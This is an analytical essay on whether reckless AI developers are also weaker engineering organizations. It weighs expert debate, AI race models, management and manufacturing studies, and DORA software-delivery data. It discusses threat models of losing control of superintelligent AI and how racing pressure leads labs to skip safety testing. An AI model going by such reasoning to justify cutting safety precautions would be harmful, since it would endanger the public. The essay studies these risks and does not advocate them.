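# Whether careless organizations are also weaker engineering organizations

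## What does it mean to say that reckless teams are weaker teams?

Several companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, are trying to build artificial intelligence (AI) that outperforms people at most intellectual work. Many researchers think such systems could do enormous harm if their makers fail to control them. The companies differ in how much they test their systems, how long they wait before releasing them and how openly they report problems. If one failure could hurt everybody, the industry's average level of care matters less than that of the least careful company able to build such a system.

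Holden Karnofsky (2022), in *Racing through a minefield*, described the bind this creates for cautious developers. If they move too fast, they may cause a catastrophe themselves, and if they move too slowly, somebody less cautious may cause one. The forum essay *Technical AI safety research plausibly increases p(doom)* (the field's slang for the probability of an AI catastrophe) describes the less cautious developers as releasing earlier, running fewer safety checks and eagerly adopting their own AI coding tools.

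Some people take comfort in the idea that reckless teams are weaker teams. Powerful AI is hard to engineer, and sloppy work tends to ruin hard engineering, so teams that skip precautions should also build systems that don't work. In its strongest form, this argument doesn't depend on good intentions or good laws. Any organization disciplined enough to make such a complicated system work would also be disciplined enough to test it before trusting it. If so, the more careless a company is, the less likely it is to build a system capable of causing a catastrophe.

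### Who holds the hope, and who rejects it

Few people seem to have explicitly defended in writing the hope that reckless teams are weaker teams, but similar arguments appear in debates over whether anyone would build a dangerous AI in the first place. The psychologist Steven Pinker, in *Tech Prophecy and the Underappreciated Causal Power of Ideas* (2019), calls the usual disaster stories "self-refuting" because they require people gifted enough to design an all-powerful machine and foolish enough to give it control of the world without testing it. Pinker treats testing as part of engineering, and points out that death rates from industrial, domestic and transport accidents have fallen by more than 95 percent since their peaks in the early twentieth century. But that history also weakens the case for the hope, because Pinker credits governments as well as engineers with the fall, and the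 firms that tolerated so many deaths around 1900 could still build railways.

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks who then worked at Facebook, came closest to expressing the hope that reckless teams are weaker in a 2019 argument on that site, preserved as *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*. LeCun wrote that the danger belongs to a fantasy world where people are "smart enough to design super-intelligent machines, yet ridiculously stupid" about the goals they give them. Cars without brakes would kill people too, he argued, but nobody has a reason to leave out the brakes. He later told TIME that nobody in 1960 would have put a thousand people on an untested transatlantic jet, and that making a jet reliable takes expertise. TIME's editors inserted a note saying that the trial and error behind modern aviation safety had killed thousands of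 passengers. Engineers could learn from those crashes because the industry and the rest of the world survived each one.

The computer scientist Stuart Russell answered LeCun in 2019 with an example from LeCun's own employer, Facebook. LeCun had mentioned that the company stopped maximizing clicks several years earlier, and more recently stopped using time spent in the app as a criterion. Russell took this as proof against LeCun's position, because a company full of able engineers had given the wrong objective to a system that reached billions of people. LeCun found the episode unremarkable because, in his view, side effects appear and people then correct them. The two agreed that skilled teams make this kind of mistake, but disagreed about whether the correction will always come in time. Yoshua Bengio, another pioneer of the field, asked who could guarantee that no person or company would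 leave out good safeguards through stupidity or greed, even if such safeguards exist.

The closest thing to an empirical defence of this claim is in *AI as Normal Technology* by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They compare four developers of self-driving cars. Waymo, which has a reputation for caution, leads on safety. Cruise expanded more aggressively, had worse safety outcomes and was due to shut down in 2025. Uber had to sell its self-driving unit, which was notoriously lax. Tesla's outcome was not yet clear. They write that market success "has been strongly correlated with safety", and they think the link is causal.

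Four companies are a small sample, and market success is not quite the same as engineering ability. Cruise lost ground in large part because it lost its license. There is little doubt that it was careless. According to an account in Scientific American, Cruise valued speed of development and expansion over safety and had no chief safety officer. But a revoked license is a penalty imposed by regulators, and it does not show that Cruise's engineers were any worse at making a car drive itself. This is consistent with Narayanan and Kapoor's argument, which relies on such penalties. They list industries, from steamboats to meatpacking, in which firms did race each other to the bottom on safety, and say the races happened because the firms could push the costs of poor safety onto others.

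Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares reject the hope that recklessness generally goes with incompetence. In the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), their answer to *Won't the most reckless companies naturally be the most incompetent* begins, "Not in general. Corner-cutting is often competitive." They cite Volkswagen's cheating on emissions tests and Boeing's 737 MAX, two scandals at companies that were and remain giants of highly competitive industries. They argue that firms cut corners because they are under pressure to bring a high-performance product to market sooner and more cheaply than their competitors, and that cutting corners often helps them do so. Even after the settlements and the damage to both brands, they say, it is not obvious that a culture of clever corner-cutting left either company less competitive.

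Two famous scandals are enough to refute the idea that recklessness always comes with incompetence, but they cannot show how often the two go together. A reckless firm that failed before it had customers would never have become a famous scandal. "Not in general" is therefore a fair summary of what the examples support, and reckless teams may still tend to be weaker.

Yudkowsky and Soares have a second objection, which would apply even if that tendency were strong. They consider the more cautious AI companies reckless too. In their view, Anthropic looks careful because observers compare it with less careful companies, but its plans are vague and it has changed its voluntary commitments at the last minute when it could not meet them. They doubt that any team using present methods could build a superintelligence, an AI far beyond human ability, without a catastrophe. On that view, it does not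 help much if the least careful company is also the weakest, because the strongest company is still not careful enough. This objection will not persuade readers who think the leading developers' precautions are adequate. They disagree with Yudkowsky and Soares about how hard AI is to control, which no study of organizations can settle.

### Carelessness and competence

The hope that reckless teams are weaker engineers is appealing partly because its terms are loose. LeCun wrote that a team would have to be "rather incompetent" to build a powerful machine without a way to amend its goals. If engineers count as competent only when their product harms nobody, then reckless teams are incompetent by definition, and calling them incompetent gives no information about what they can build. Recklessness and engineering weakness therefore need separate definitions.

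Carelessness here means an organization's habit of skipping precautions that it knows of or could easily know of. This excludes single lapses and hazards that nobody could have foreseen. A company that skips its checks for ten years is careless even if no harm follows.

It matters a great deal whom carelessness harms, and when. Internal carelessness soon harms the team's own work. A baker who never checks the oven temperature loses the morning's bread, and programmers who don't test their code must repair it the following week. External carelessness harms other people or causes harm much later. If the baker pours used frying fat down the drain, the bread comes out fine, but months later the sewer blocks under somebody else's street. An AI company that skips tests for dangerous capabilities, such as help with making weapons, is careless in this second way, and its model may be no worse as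 a product.

The strongest intuition behind the hope that reckless teams are weaker concerns carelessness that harms a team's own work. A team whose robot keeps walking off ledges has to learn about safeguards or it will have no robot, so any team that builds a very capable machine must have learned some safety engineering. But those safeguards protect the machine and the project, and a team could become expert at them without knowing anything about protecting bystanders, because its daily work never required it.

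Courts that award damages and regulators that can revoke licenses can turn harm to others into a loss for the firm, which is roughly what happened to Cruise. Narayanan and Kapoor contrast cars with social media, where researchers still dispute which harms the products cause, so the companies have faced much milder consequences.

Engineering competence means the ability to build technically demanding systems that do what their makers want, judged apart from the harm they do to others. By this standard, the engineers who wrote Volkswagen's cheating software were competent, because it did what the company wanted. An AI that escaped its makers' control is a harder case. It would be an engineering failure, because it would not be doing what they wanted, but the failure would become apparent only after the team had built something powerful. The danger a careless team poses therefore depends on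 how powerful a system it can build before its neglect causes a failure.

### Three different claims

"Reckless teams are weaker teams" can mean at least three things, and evidence for one of them is easily mistaken for evidence for another.

The mildest reading is that careless organizations are weaker on average, which is a claim about correlation. Correlation measures how closely two traits rise and fall together, on a scale from -1 to 1, where unrelated traits score near 0. Outdoor temperature and heating bills have a correlation near -1, because bills drop as the weather warms. Testing the claim requires many organizations and separate measures of care and competence. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026), an audit of safety tests for AI models, found that models with similar capability scores differed in safety depending on which organization had made them, so a measure of competence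 can't stand in for a measure of care. The audit's correlations were also uncertain. The correlation between a model's capability and its resistance to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get a model past its refusals, was +0.08 across 21 models and +0.34 across a larger set of 41. Even with 41 models, the plausible range ran from +0.03 to +0.60. A correlation across frontier AI companies would be harder to estimate, because there are far fewer than 41 of them.

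A bolder reading is that carelessness makes organizations weaker. A correlation alone cannot establish this, because weakness may instead make organizations careless. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), players in a simplified race chose between safe and unsafe development, and those who had fallen behind leaned more towards the unsafe option. If companies behave like those players, weak companies will tend to be careless even if carelessness does not harm their engineering. Outside pressure could produce the same pattern. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored the documents in which AI companies set out how they will manage severe risks. On governance, it gave Anthropic 49 percent, OpenAI 35, Microsoft 25 and Amazon 21. One explanation it offers is that companies with less capable models face less pressure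 to show their risk management in public.

Evidence that recklessness makes a team weaker has to show how the team's output changes when its precautions change but its money, people and task stay the same. The theory of AI races mostly assumes the opposite, that cutting precautions speeds a team up. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) sets out the best-known model, by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman. Each firm has a capability *c*, which is how fast it could develop the technology with no precautions, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 and 1. The firm with the highest score, *c* − *s*, wins the race, and the world then avoids disaster with a probability equal to the winner's *s*. For example, an able, careful firm with *c* = 0.9 and *s* = 0.8 scores 0.1, while a weaker, careless one with *c* = 0.6 and *s* = 0.2 scores 0.4. The weaker firm wins, and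 the chance of disaster is 80 percent. To overtake it, the abler firm would have to cut its own safety below 0.5, and its willingness to do so depends on how bad it thinks a rival's victory would be compared with a disaster.

That example depends entirely on the minus sign, which represents the model's assumption that precautions reduce speed. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), which reviews later work of this kind, treats the trade-off as a familiar mechanism. The hope is that the sign should be a plus. It might well be a plus for internal carelessness, where neglect creates repair work for the team itself, and a minus for external carelessness, where skipping a test just saves time.

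The boldest reading is that no careless organization will be strong enough to be dangerous, and only this would remove the danger. The other two readings compare organizations with one another, but this one makes a claim about every careless organization, so a single exception would disprove it. Careless organizations could be weaker on average and still include many exceptions. Suppose that carelessness and competence had a correlation of -0.5, which would be a strong result for research on organizations, and that both traits followed a bell curve. One in three of the organizations in the more careless half would still belong to the more competent half. The correlation could also be different among companies at the frontier, because they are not a random sample of all organizations.

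Narayanan and Kapoor, who believe in the causal link, concede the point about exceptions. They write that it is little consolation that a careless company will eventually go out of business if the company is so big that it "might take down civilization with it". They think such concentrated power is a bigger problem than AI accidents and want policy to prevent it, which is a different remedy from relying on incompetence to limit careless companies. A tendency for careless teams to be weaker would still help, because it would mean fewer dangerous contenders and perhaps give careful teams more time to build defences. But anyone who wants to rely on a ceiling on what careless organizations can achieve has to look at the most capable ones on record and explain what would have stopped them.

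## Why might carelessness and weak engineering go together?

If careless organizations are weaker at engineering on average, there are at least three possible reasons. Skipping precautions may create enough repair work to slow a team down. Bad managers may cause both carelessness and poor engineering. Teams that are already behind may cut corners to catch up.

The reason matters to anyone worried about a careless, well-funded AI company. If carelessness weakens engineering by creating repair work, it would hold the company back for as long as the company stayed careless. If bad management causes both problems, the company could hire better managers, and it would probably become more careful as it became stronger. But if teams are careless because they are behind, carelessness itself may not hold anybody back, and a company that is careless for some other reason could be as strong as any.

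### Repair work

Programmers who skip a test save the time it would have taken, and accept a higher chance that something will break. Let *s* be the time saved, Δp the added chance of a failure, and *c* the time that a failure costs the team itself. (These letters have nothing to do with the *c* and *s* of the race model.) On average, skipping the test saves the team time only if

s > Δp × c

Suppose a software change takes 1 day with tests and 0.9 days without them. With tests, 5 percent of changes fail; without them, 20 percent do, and each failure takes 3 days to repair. Skipping the tests saves 0.1 days per change but adds an average of 0.15 × 3 = 0.45 days of repairs. A careful team that runs the tests therefore needs an average of 1 + 0.05 × 3 = 1.15 days per change, while a careless team that skips them needs 0.9 + 0.2 × 3 = 1.5. In 60 working days, the careful team finishes about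 52 changes and the careless team finishes 40.

Now suppose that people outside the team deal with the consequences of its failures, while the engineers, tests and failure rates stay the same. The careful team needs 1.0 days per change and the careless team needs 0.9, so over 60 days the careful team finishes 60 changes and the careless team finishes about 67. The same careless habit can therefore slow a team down or speed it up, depending on whether the team has to deal with the consequences itself.

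In practice, the team often bears part of the loss. With these numbers, skipping tests stops saving the team time overall once each failure loses it more than two-thirds of a day, or 22 percent of the full three days. A court or regulator could therefore make testing worthwhile without charging the team for all the damage.

A company's own losses give it much less reason to guard against rare disasters, because it cannot lose more than everything it has. Suppose a safety check takes 10 days and removes a 1-in-1,000 chance of a disaster that would wipe out ten years of the company's work, or about 2,500 working days. The check prevents an expected loss of 2.5 days, so the company still saves time on average by skipping it, however many other people the disaster would hurt.

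Under the rule, greater skill could favor either skipping tests or writing them. A team that could repair any failure in half a day would need 1.025 days per change with tests and 1.0 without, so it would save a little time by skipping them. But skilled teams may also write tests that run faster, which would reduce the time testing adds. The rule does not determine which effect is larger.

The aluminum company Alcoa is a well-known case of precautions improving the work itself. According to an essay in MIT Sloan Management Review (2024) by a former head of the US workplace safety agency, the company was struggling with profits and safety when Paul O'Neill became chief executive in 1987. O'Neill set a goal of zero injuries in all 342 of its facilities. Managers found they could not eliminate injuries without understanding the manufacturing process and controlling it tightly. Costs fell, quality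 and productivity rose, and six years later sales were growing by 15 percent a year.

Alcoa is an encouraging example because injuries harmed its workers more than the company, yet protecting the workers improved the product. Safety and quality required the same knowledge of the process. Not every precaution has this overlap. Finding out whether an AI model would help somebody make a weapon may teach its developers little about how to make it write better code. Alcoa is also a single company, chosen as an example by an advocate of workplace safety, and a new chief executive changes many things at once.

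If repair work is the main reason for the correlation, a team that adds precautions should get more done with the same people and budget. The effect should be strongest where a team soon has to deal with its own failures, as in software. Surveys by the DORA program have usually found that faster software teams also have fewer failures. The effect should weaken or reverse where somebody else has to deal with the failures.

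### Good management

Another possible explanation for Alcoa's results is that O'Neill was a good manager who would have raised output even if the injury rate had stayed the same. Good managers notice worn machines, hire suitable people and follow up on problems, which could make an organization both more careful and better at its work.

The best evidence that management affects performance comes from the World Management Survey. *Measuring and Explaining Management Practices across Firms and Countries* (Bloom and Van Reenen, 2007) examined 732 medium-sized manufacturers in the United States, Britain, France and Germany. Interviewers scored each firm from 1 to 5 on 18 practices, including how it monitored production, set targets and decided whom to promote. Firms with higher scores were more productive, more profitable and more likely to survive. Weak competition and the custom of passing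 control to the eldest son accounted for about half of the long tail of very badly managed firms.

The survey covered 11,383 firms in 34 countries by the time of *Management as a Technology?* (Bloom, Sadun and Van Reenen, 2016). The interviewers tried to keep a firm's reputation from influencing its score. They asked plant managers open questions, such as how they tracked production, without telling them that they were scoring the answers. The interviewers did not know how well the firm was doing, and the researchers took the financial data from separate company accounts. When a second interviewer questioned a different plant manager at the same firm, the two scores had a correlation of 0.51, so the scores are noisy but reflect real differences between firms.

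Firms that scored one standard deviation higher on management, roughly the gap between an average firm and one that beats 84 percent of firms, had about 37 percent higher output per worker. The difference in output fell to about 16 percent after the researchers accounted for capital, workers' education, industry and other differences. Firms whose scores improved between surveys also tended to become more productive, though the effect was smaller.

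Successful firms might be able to afford better management, so the survey alone cannot show whether good management causes success or results from it. In *Does Management Matter?*, Bloom, Eifert and colleagues tested this by giving free management consulting to randomly chosen plants at large textile firms in India and comparing them with plants that did not get it. Adopting the recommended practices raised productivity by 17 percent in the first year, through better quality, greater efficiency and smaller inventories. The changes also led the firms to open more plants within three years.

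Some of these practices are precautions. Another version of *Does Management Matter?* lists regularly maintaining machines and continually refining quality control as good practices. The Indian experiment therefore also supports the repair-work explanation, because a firm that maintains its looms has fewer breakdowns and less spoiled cloth. The experiment is good evidence that internal carelessness makes organizations weaker, at least when they start from a low level.

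The experiment also found that lack of information was the main reason the firms had not adopted these profitable practices, and that competition had not driven the badly managed ones out of business. This is a reason to be cautious about relying on competition to remove careless firms, since they can last for many years while being weaker than they need to be.

None of this shows that well-managed firms take better care of other people, because the management score does not measure care. *Human resource management practices and organizational injury rates* (Turner, Barling and colleagues, 2021) comes closer, because it tested whether management practices predict injuries. Independent observers visited 49 organizations in Britain and rated five practices: careful hiring, extensive training, performance appraisal, high pay compared with the market, and empowerment (giving workers more say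 over their work). The researchers compared these ratings with the injuries that a national regulator recorded one and two years later. Only empowerment predicted fewer injuries after they allowed for industry risk, organization size and the other four practices.

With only 49 organizations, the study could easily have missed real effects of the other practices. But there is also evidence that some forms of good management make safety worse. Turner and colleagues cite a study of 86 manufacturers in which firms that paid for performance had more injuries, yet firms score higher on the World Management Survey for rewarding performance. Paying people by output may increase both output and accidents if nobody measures the accidents as closely.

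If management is the main cause, replacing a badly run company's managers would improve its engineering more than forcing it to perform more safety checks, which would help only to the extent that they reduced repair work. Better managers might not protect outsiders, though, because that also depends on what their employer asks them to achieve. Volkswagen, for example, needed competent managers as well as competent engineers to produce its cheating software.

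### Falling behind

The third possibility is that weak engineering leads to carelessness, rather than the reverse. A company that expects to lose if it is careful has a reason to take risks, just as a losing football team sends its goalkeeper forward near the end of a match.

The race model described earlier, in which the team with the highest capability minus safety wins, formalizes this idea. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) assigns each team a random capability between zero and a maximum. Each team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 minus its "enmity", so a team with an enmity of 1 thinks a rival's victory is as bad as a disaster. The paper then finds the equilibrium, in which no team would gain by changing only its own choice.

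In the earlier example, a weak firm won by skipping precautions, but each firm's level of safety was fixed. When firms adjust their safety in response to one another, the most capable firm wins in every version of the model. How its capability affects its safety depends on what the firms know.

If no team knows anybody's capability, including its own, all of them choose the same level of safety. Capability and care are then unrelated.

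If each team knows only its own capability, weaker teams choose less safety. A team's safety equals its capability divided by *e*(*n* − 1) + 1, up to a limit of 1, where *e* is the enmity and *n* is the number of teams. With five teams and an enmity of 1, the divisor is 5, so a team with a capability of 4 chooses a safety of 0.8 and a team with a capability of 1 chooses 0.2. The weak team has little to lose from cutting precautions, because the added danger matters to it only if it wins, which is unlikely.

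This version comes closest to the hope that reckless teams are weaker, but disaster can still be likely. Suppose the five teams' capabilities range only from 0 to 1, so that skipping precautions matters as much to the race as ability does. Each team's safety is still exactly one-fifth of its capability, so the two have a correlation of 1. The most careful team wins every time, but even the strongest possible team chooses a safety of only 0.2, and the overall probability of disaster is 83 percent.

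When every team knows every other team's capability, the winner's safety depends on its lead over the runner-up. With an enmity of 1, a leader that is 0.3 ahead chooses a safety of 0.3, which leaves a 70 percent chance of disaster. If it chose a higher safety, the runner-up could overtake it by cutting its own precautions. With an enmity of 0.5, the same leader can choose a safety of 0.6, because the runner-up would rather let it win than take such a large risk. Two nearly level teams are both under pressure to take almost no precautions, however capable they are.

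AI companies publish test results and sell their models to one another's engineers, so they know a good deal about their rivals' capabilities. The last version of the model is therefore the most realistic of the three, and it gives the least support to the idea that strong teams will be careful. "Capability" in this model is also broader than engineering competence. As *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* explains, it includes money and other resources as well as talent, so a rich company with ordinary engineers could score highly.

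The model *AI arms race* leaves out repair work. A reader raised this objection on the forum LessWrong, suggesting that developers may need to be safe in at least some respects to be effective in the real world. This applies more to internal carelessness than to external carelessness.

The game mentioned earlier offers some experimental evidence for this explanation, because players who had fallen behind leaned towards the unsafe option. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* analyzed the choices of 338 people who played in pairs. Each round, a safe choice moved a player forward one step and an unsafe choice one and a half. Unsafe choices also raised the chance that a winner would lose everything, up to 10, 60 or 90 percent.

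The evidence that falling behind matters is weaker than the title suggests. The researchers had planned to test whether players were more careful when the maximum risk was 90 percent than when it was 60 percent, and whether more risk-averse people played more safely. Neither effect appeared. They found the effect of race position in a later, exploratory analysis, where it was statistically significant in only one of the two fullest versions. The opponent's last move predicted players' choices more reliably. Players were more likely to choose the unsafe option right after their opponent had done so.

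Winners also tended to have made more unsafe choices than losers, as one would expect in a game where unsafe choices are faster. Players who are behind look more reckless during the race, but by the end recklessness seems to go with success, because some of the players who took risks have moved to the front.

Organizations in the lead can also fear falling behind. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that officials could come to tolerate a more than 10 percent risk of losing control of AI if the alternative was to lag behind a rival country. A strong government or company can reason this way if it thinks it might soon be weak.

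If falling behind is the main cause of carelessness, giving a weak team a comfortable lead should make it more careful, and making it take more precautions should put it further behind. Pressure may have a similar effect in ordinary business, where firms trying to meet earnings forecasts seem to have more workplace injuries. But pressure can also make strong firms careless, so the careless firms will not necessarily be the weak ones.

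### When care and speed compete

The race model assumes that care slows a team down, but repair work suggests that it speeds a team up. Researchers who study factories have argued over much the same question since the 1960s. The traditional view was that a factory can improve its quality, speed, reliability or costs only by doing worse on some of the others. The Institute for Manufacturing's *Trade-off Models* illustrates this view with a see-saw.

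*On theory in operations management* (Schmenner and Swink, 1998) proposes a theory of performance frontiers that allows both sides to be right. A plant's performance frontier is the set of best results it could get with its current machines and methods, such as the lowest possible defect rate at each speed. A plant that falls short of its frontier can improve several things at once by removing waste. For example, if a badly adjusted machine jams every hour and scratches every tenth part, adjusting it properly makes the line both faster and more accurate. If every machine is already in perfect order, the only way to get fewer scratches may be to run the line more slowly. The plant then has to choose between speed and accuracy until it gets better equipment or methods, which would move the frontier itself.

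Badly run plants should therefore be able to become faster and more careful at the same time, while the best-run plants face trade-offs between speed and care. The Indian textile firms, for example, began with poor maintenance and quality control, so better practices could improve both quality and productivity. It would be risky to expect the same from a firm that already does these things well.

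Ferdows and De Meyer (1990), in *Lasting Improvements in Manufacturing Performance*, went further and argued that even good manufacturers can avoid many trade-offs if they make improvements in the right order. They compared the process to building a cone of sand, with quality at the base, followed by dependability, speed and low cost. Each new layer needs more sand underneath, so a company has to keep improving quality even while it works on cost. As an illustration, they suggested that cutting costs by 10 percent might require improving speed by 15 percent, dependability by 25 percent and quality by 40 percent.

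The evidence came from a survey in which 167 large European manufacturers estimated how their own performance had changed between 1985 and 1987. Sixty-two percent improved on at least two of four measures. If trade-offs were the rule, most of the firms that improved should have improved on only one. Companies that did well on quality, punctual delivery, speed of new products or stock turnover had emphasized "zero defects" programs more than companies that made no progress on the same measure.

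The survey's evidence for the order of the layers was much less clear. Among the firms that improved in several ways, cost and delivery had improved more often than quality, although quality is supposed to come first. Improvements in quality and in production cost had a correlation of only 0.04. Ferdows and De Meyer did not claim to have proved their model. They replied that lower costs take time to arrive and that many of the firms may have been removing waste. The second explanation would weaken their argument against trade-offs, which assumed that most of the firms had little waste to remove.

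The hope that reckless teams are weaker depends partly on how soon neglect hurts them. Ferdows and De Meyer were interested in lasting improvements, and they accepted that a factory can cut its costs for a while by neglecting its equipment. A careless AI team could likewise be ahead for a year or two before its neglect slowed it down. That lead may not help it much in a market that lasts for decades, but it might be long enough to win a race to build a dangerous system.

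Later research gives some support to the view that organizations that do well in one area tend to do well in others. Mapes (2002) found that high-performing plants had more consistent processing times and threw away less of what they made. Rosenzweig and Easton (2010), in *Tradeoffs in Manufacturing?*, combined two decades of studies and found that manufacturers, on average, did not report trade-offs among quality, delivery, flexibility and cost.

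That finding does not rule out a trade-off within each manufacturer, because most of the studies compared different manufacturers at a single time, as Rosenzweig and Easton themselves pointed out. People with large houses also tend to have expensive cars because they are richer, but each of them still has to divide their money between the two. Similarly, a well-managed factory can beat a badly managed one on both speed and quality and still have to slow down to reduce defects further. *Impact pathways*, a later article on how firms develop such abilities, reports that researchers have rejected both the trade-off model and the sand cone as universal laws, and that some have found the sand cone's layers in a different order.

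A more basic limit of the factory studies is that they measure things that matter to the manufacturer or its customers, including quality, which mostly means whether a product matches its design. A chemical plant could score well on all of these measures while poisoning a river. The research is therefore mainly about internal carelessness, and there it gives fairly good reasons to expect careless organizations to be weaker on average.

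It is less clear what to expect of the leading AI companies. A company can have the world's most capable model and still be far from its own performance frontier if it built that model by buying more computing power than anyone else and wasting much of it. Such a company could become both faster and more careful by working more efficiently. A rival that had already removed most of its waste would have to give up some speed for each additional precaution.

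## Do software teams that ship faster also break less?

Software is a good place to test whether repair work slows careless teams down, because the people who write a faulty change usually have to fix it themselves, often within hours. Software teams also release changes so often that researchers can count how many they make and how many go wrong.

Most of the evidence comes from DORA (DevOps Research and Assessment), a research program that surveys software professionals every year. In DevOps, programmers work closely with the operations staff who run their software, and automate as much of the testing and release as they can. The surveys began at Puppet Labs, a company that sold automation tools. Its *2013 State of DevOps Report* was based on a December 2012 survey of more than 4,000 programmers and operations staff. Nicole Forsgren, Jez Humble and Gene Kim then worked on the surveys together,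 and their work grew into DORA, which became part of Google Cloud in 2018.

DORA became famous for reporting that the software teams releasing most often also had the fewest failures. It had seemed obvious that a team had to choose between frequent changes and reliable software. In a foreword to DORA's *State of AI-assisted Software Development* (2025), Kim describes the older way of working, in which a release took hundreds of risky manual steps and often caused chaos, so companies dared to do it only once a year.

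### The five measures

DORA asks people about the main application or service they work on. Three of its measures describe throughput, which is how many changes a team gets into use and how quickly:

- Lead time is how long a finished change takes to reach users.
- Deployment frequency is how often the team releases changes.
- Recovery time is how long the team takes to recover when a release fails.

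The other two describe instability, which is how often changes fail or force unplanned repairs:

- Change fail rate is the share of releases that cause trouble needing immediate attention.
- Rework rate is the share of releases that the team did not plan and made only to fix a bug that users had run into.

For example, if a team makes 50 releases in a month and 5 of them break something, its change fail rate is 10 percent. If 8 of the 50 were unplanned bug fixes, its rework rate is 16 percent.

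Teams differ widely on these measures. In the 2025 survey, 16 percent of respondents said their organization released changes several times a day, while 24 percent said it did so once a month or less. The typical change fail rate was between 8 and 16 percent, but 18 percent of respondents reported a rate above 32 percent.

### How the finding arose

The 2013 report found that high-performing organizations released code 30 times as often as others, with half as many failures. For Puppet Labs' *2014 State of DevOps Report* (2014), researchers sought stronger evidence from more than 9,200 survey responses. They wanted to combine lead time, deployment frequency, recovery time and change fail rate into a single score. That makes sense only if the measures rise and fall together closely enough to be signs of one underlying trait, which statisticians call a factor.

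The researchers left change fail rate out of the score because it had no significant correlation with the other three measures. High performers on those three still had change fail rates 50 percent lower than everybody else's, but recovery time was the only measure of stability left in the score.

Recovery time reflects a team's speed much more than its care. A team that needs three weeks to release any change will probably be slow to release a repair, while a team that needs an hour can release a repair just as quickly even if it wrote the original change carelessly. DORA's *Accelerate State of DevOps* (2024) moved recovery time from stability to throughput and added rework rate, which formed a separate, reliable factor with change fail rate. Under this newer definition, the 2014 score consisted of three measures of speed and none of stability.

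Another result from the 2014 survey fits poorly with the repair-work explanation. Automated testing correlated with shorter lead times, but no practice, including testing, correlated strongly with change fail rate. If testing speeds teams up by preventing failures, teams that test more should have fewer failures. The survey's question about failures may have been a poor one, however. DORA later changed how people answered it, and its connection with the other measures improved.

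Later surveys included change fail rate again and reported much larger differences. According to Puppet Labs' *2015 State of DevOps Report* (2015), high performers had 60 times fewer failures than low performers. InfoQ (2015) compared this with a ratio of 3 for the year before. The ratio was back to 3 in Puppet and DORA's *2016 State of DevOps Report* (2016). The difference between good and bad teams is unlikely to have grown twentyfold in a year and then shrunk again. A change in the questions, the respondents or how teams were grouped seems more likely, so the size of the ratio in any one year deserves little weight.

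These ratios also leave out the teams in the middle. Each year the researchers used cluster analysis, a statistical method that sorts similar responses into groups, and then named the groups according to how well they seemed to perform. The names changed between 2016 and 2024, but the release frequencies line up well enough to compare the two years:

| How often the group released changes | Change fail rate in 2016 | Change fail rate in 2024 |
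|---|---|---|
| Several times a day | 0–15% ("high") | 5% ("elite") |
| Between once a day and once a week | no such group | 20% ("high") |
| Between once a week and once a month | 31–45% ("medium") | 10% ("medium") |
| Between once a month and once every six months | 16–30% ("low") | 40% ("low") |

The fastest teams had the lowest change fail rate in both 2016 and 2024, but among the other teams, faster groups did not always have fewer failures. In 2016, the slowest group had fewer failures than the middle group. In 2024, the "medium" group was slower than the "high" group but had half its change fail rate. DORA acknowledges that it chose to call the faster of these two groups "high" and the more stable one "medium", and says there may be no universal answer about which is better.

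In the two middle groups, which made up 57 percent of the 2024 respondents, the slower teams were more reliable. More than half of the teams in the survey did noticeably better on throughput than on stability, or the reverse. The hope that careless teams are slow therefore fits the two ends of the range much better than the middle.

Puppet and DORA's *2017 State of DevOps Report* suggests how teams can become fast but unreliable. Low performers released more often and had shorter lead times than in the previous year, but they also had more failures and took longer to recover. Puppet and DORA suspected that pressure to release faster had led these teams to neglect quality. The survey did not follow the same teams from year to year, so this is an interpretation, but the behavior it describes resembles that of the players in the race experiment who took more risks when they were behind.

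### Failures per release and failures per year

Change fail rate can make fast teams look more careful than they are, because it counts failed releases, and a release can contain one small change or a hundred.

Suppose two teams write equally good code, and each small change has a 2 percent chance of containing a serious fault. One team releases every change on its own, so 2 percent of its releases fail. The other releases changes in batches of 20, and a release fails if any of the 20 is faulty. The probability of that is 1 − 0.98²⁰, or about 33 percent. The two teams make the same number of mistakes, but the slower team's change fail rate is more than 16 times as high.

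Releasing changes in small batches is a useful precaution because a programmer can find a fault much more easily in a release with one change than in a release with twenty. DORA has long recommended it. But some of the link between speed and stability may come from batch size rather than from how carefully people write and test their code.

A team that releases often can have a low failure rate and still have many failures. To calculate their 2016 ratios, Puppet and DORA assumed that high performers made 1,460 releases a year, of which 7.5 percent failed, and that low performers made 7, of which 23 percent failed. On those figures, high performers had about 110 failures a year and low performers had fewer than 2. Puppet and DORA also assumed that high performers recovered from a failure in an hour and low performers in a day, so high performers would spend about 110 hours a year recovering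 and low performers about 39.

For most software, comparing teams by their total number of failures is unfair to the fast ones. Their failures are probably smaller, and they deliver far more improvements. A button that stops working for an hour does little lasting harm. But if a failure could do irreversible damage, recovering quickly helps much less, and the number of failures may matter more than the share of releases that fail.

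### Seven kinds of team

For the 2025 survey, DORA replaced its low-to-elite ranking with seven profiles. It grouped people by throughput, instability, burnout, friction in their work, and how well they thought their team and product were doing.

| Profile | Share of respondents | Description |
|---|---|---|
| Harmonious high-achievers | 20% | Fast and stable, with little burnout |
| Pragmatic performers | 20% | Fast and stable, with average burnout and friction |
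| Stable and methodical | 15% | Stable and valuable work at a slow pace |
| Constrained by process | 17% | Stable, but with little impact and high burnout |
| High impact, low cadence | 7% | Effective people and strong products, but slow and unstable delivery |
| Legacy bottleneck | 11% | Regular updates, but frequent failures and weak products |
| Foundational challenges | 10% | Slow, unstable and struggling on most measures |

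DORA concludes that the trade-off between speed and stability is "a myth", because 40 percent of respondents belong to the two profiles that are good at both. That is good evidence against a strict trade-off across teams, which should have produced a range from fast, fragile teams to slow, reliable ones. But, as with factories, a team that is ahead on both measures may still have to choose between getting faster and becoming more stable.

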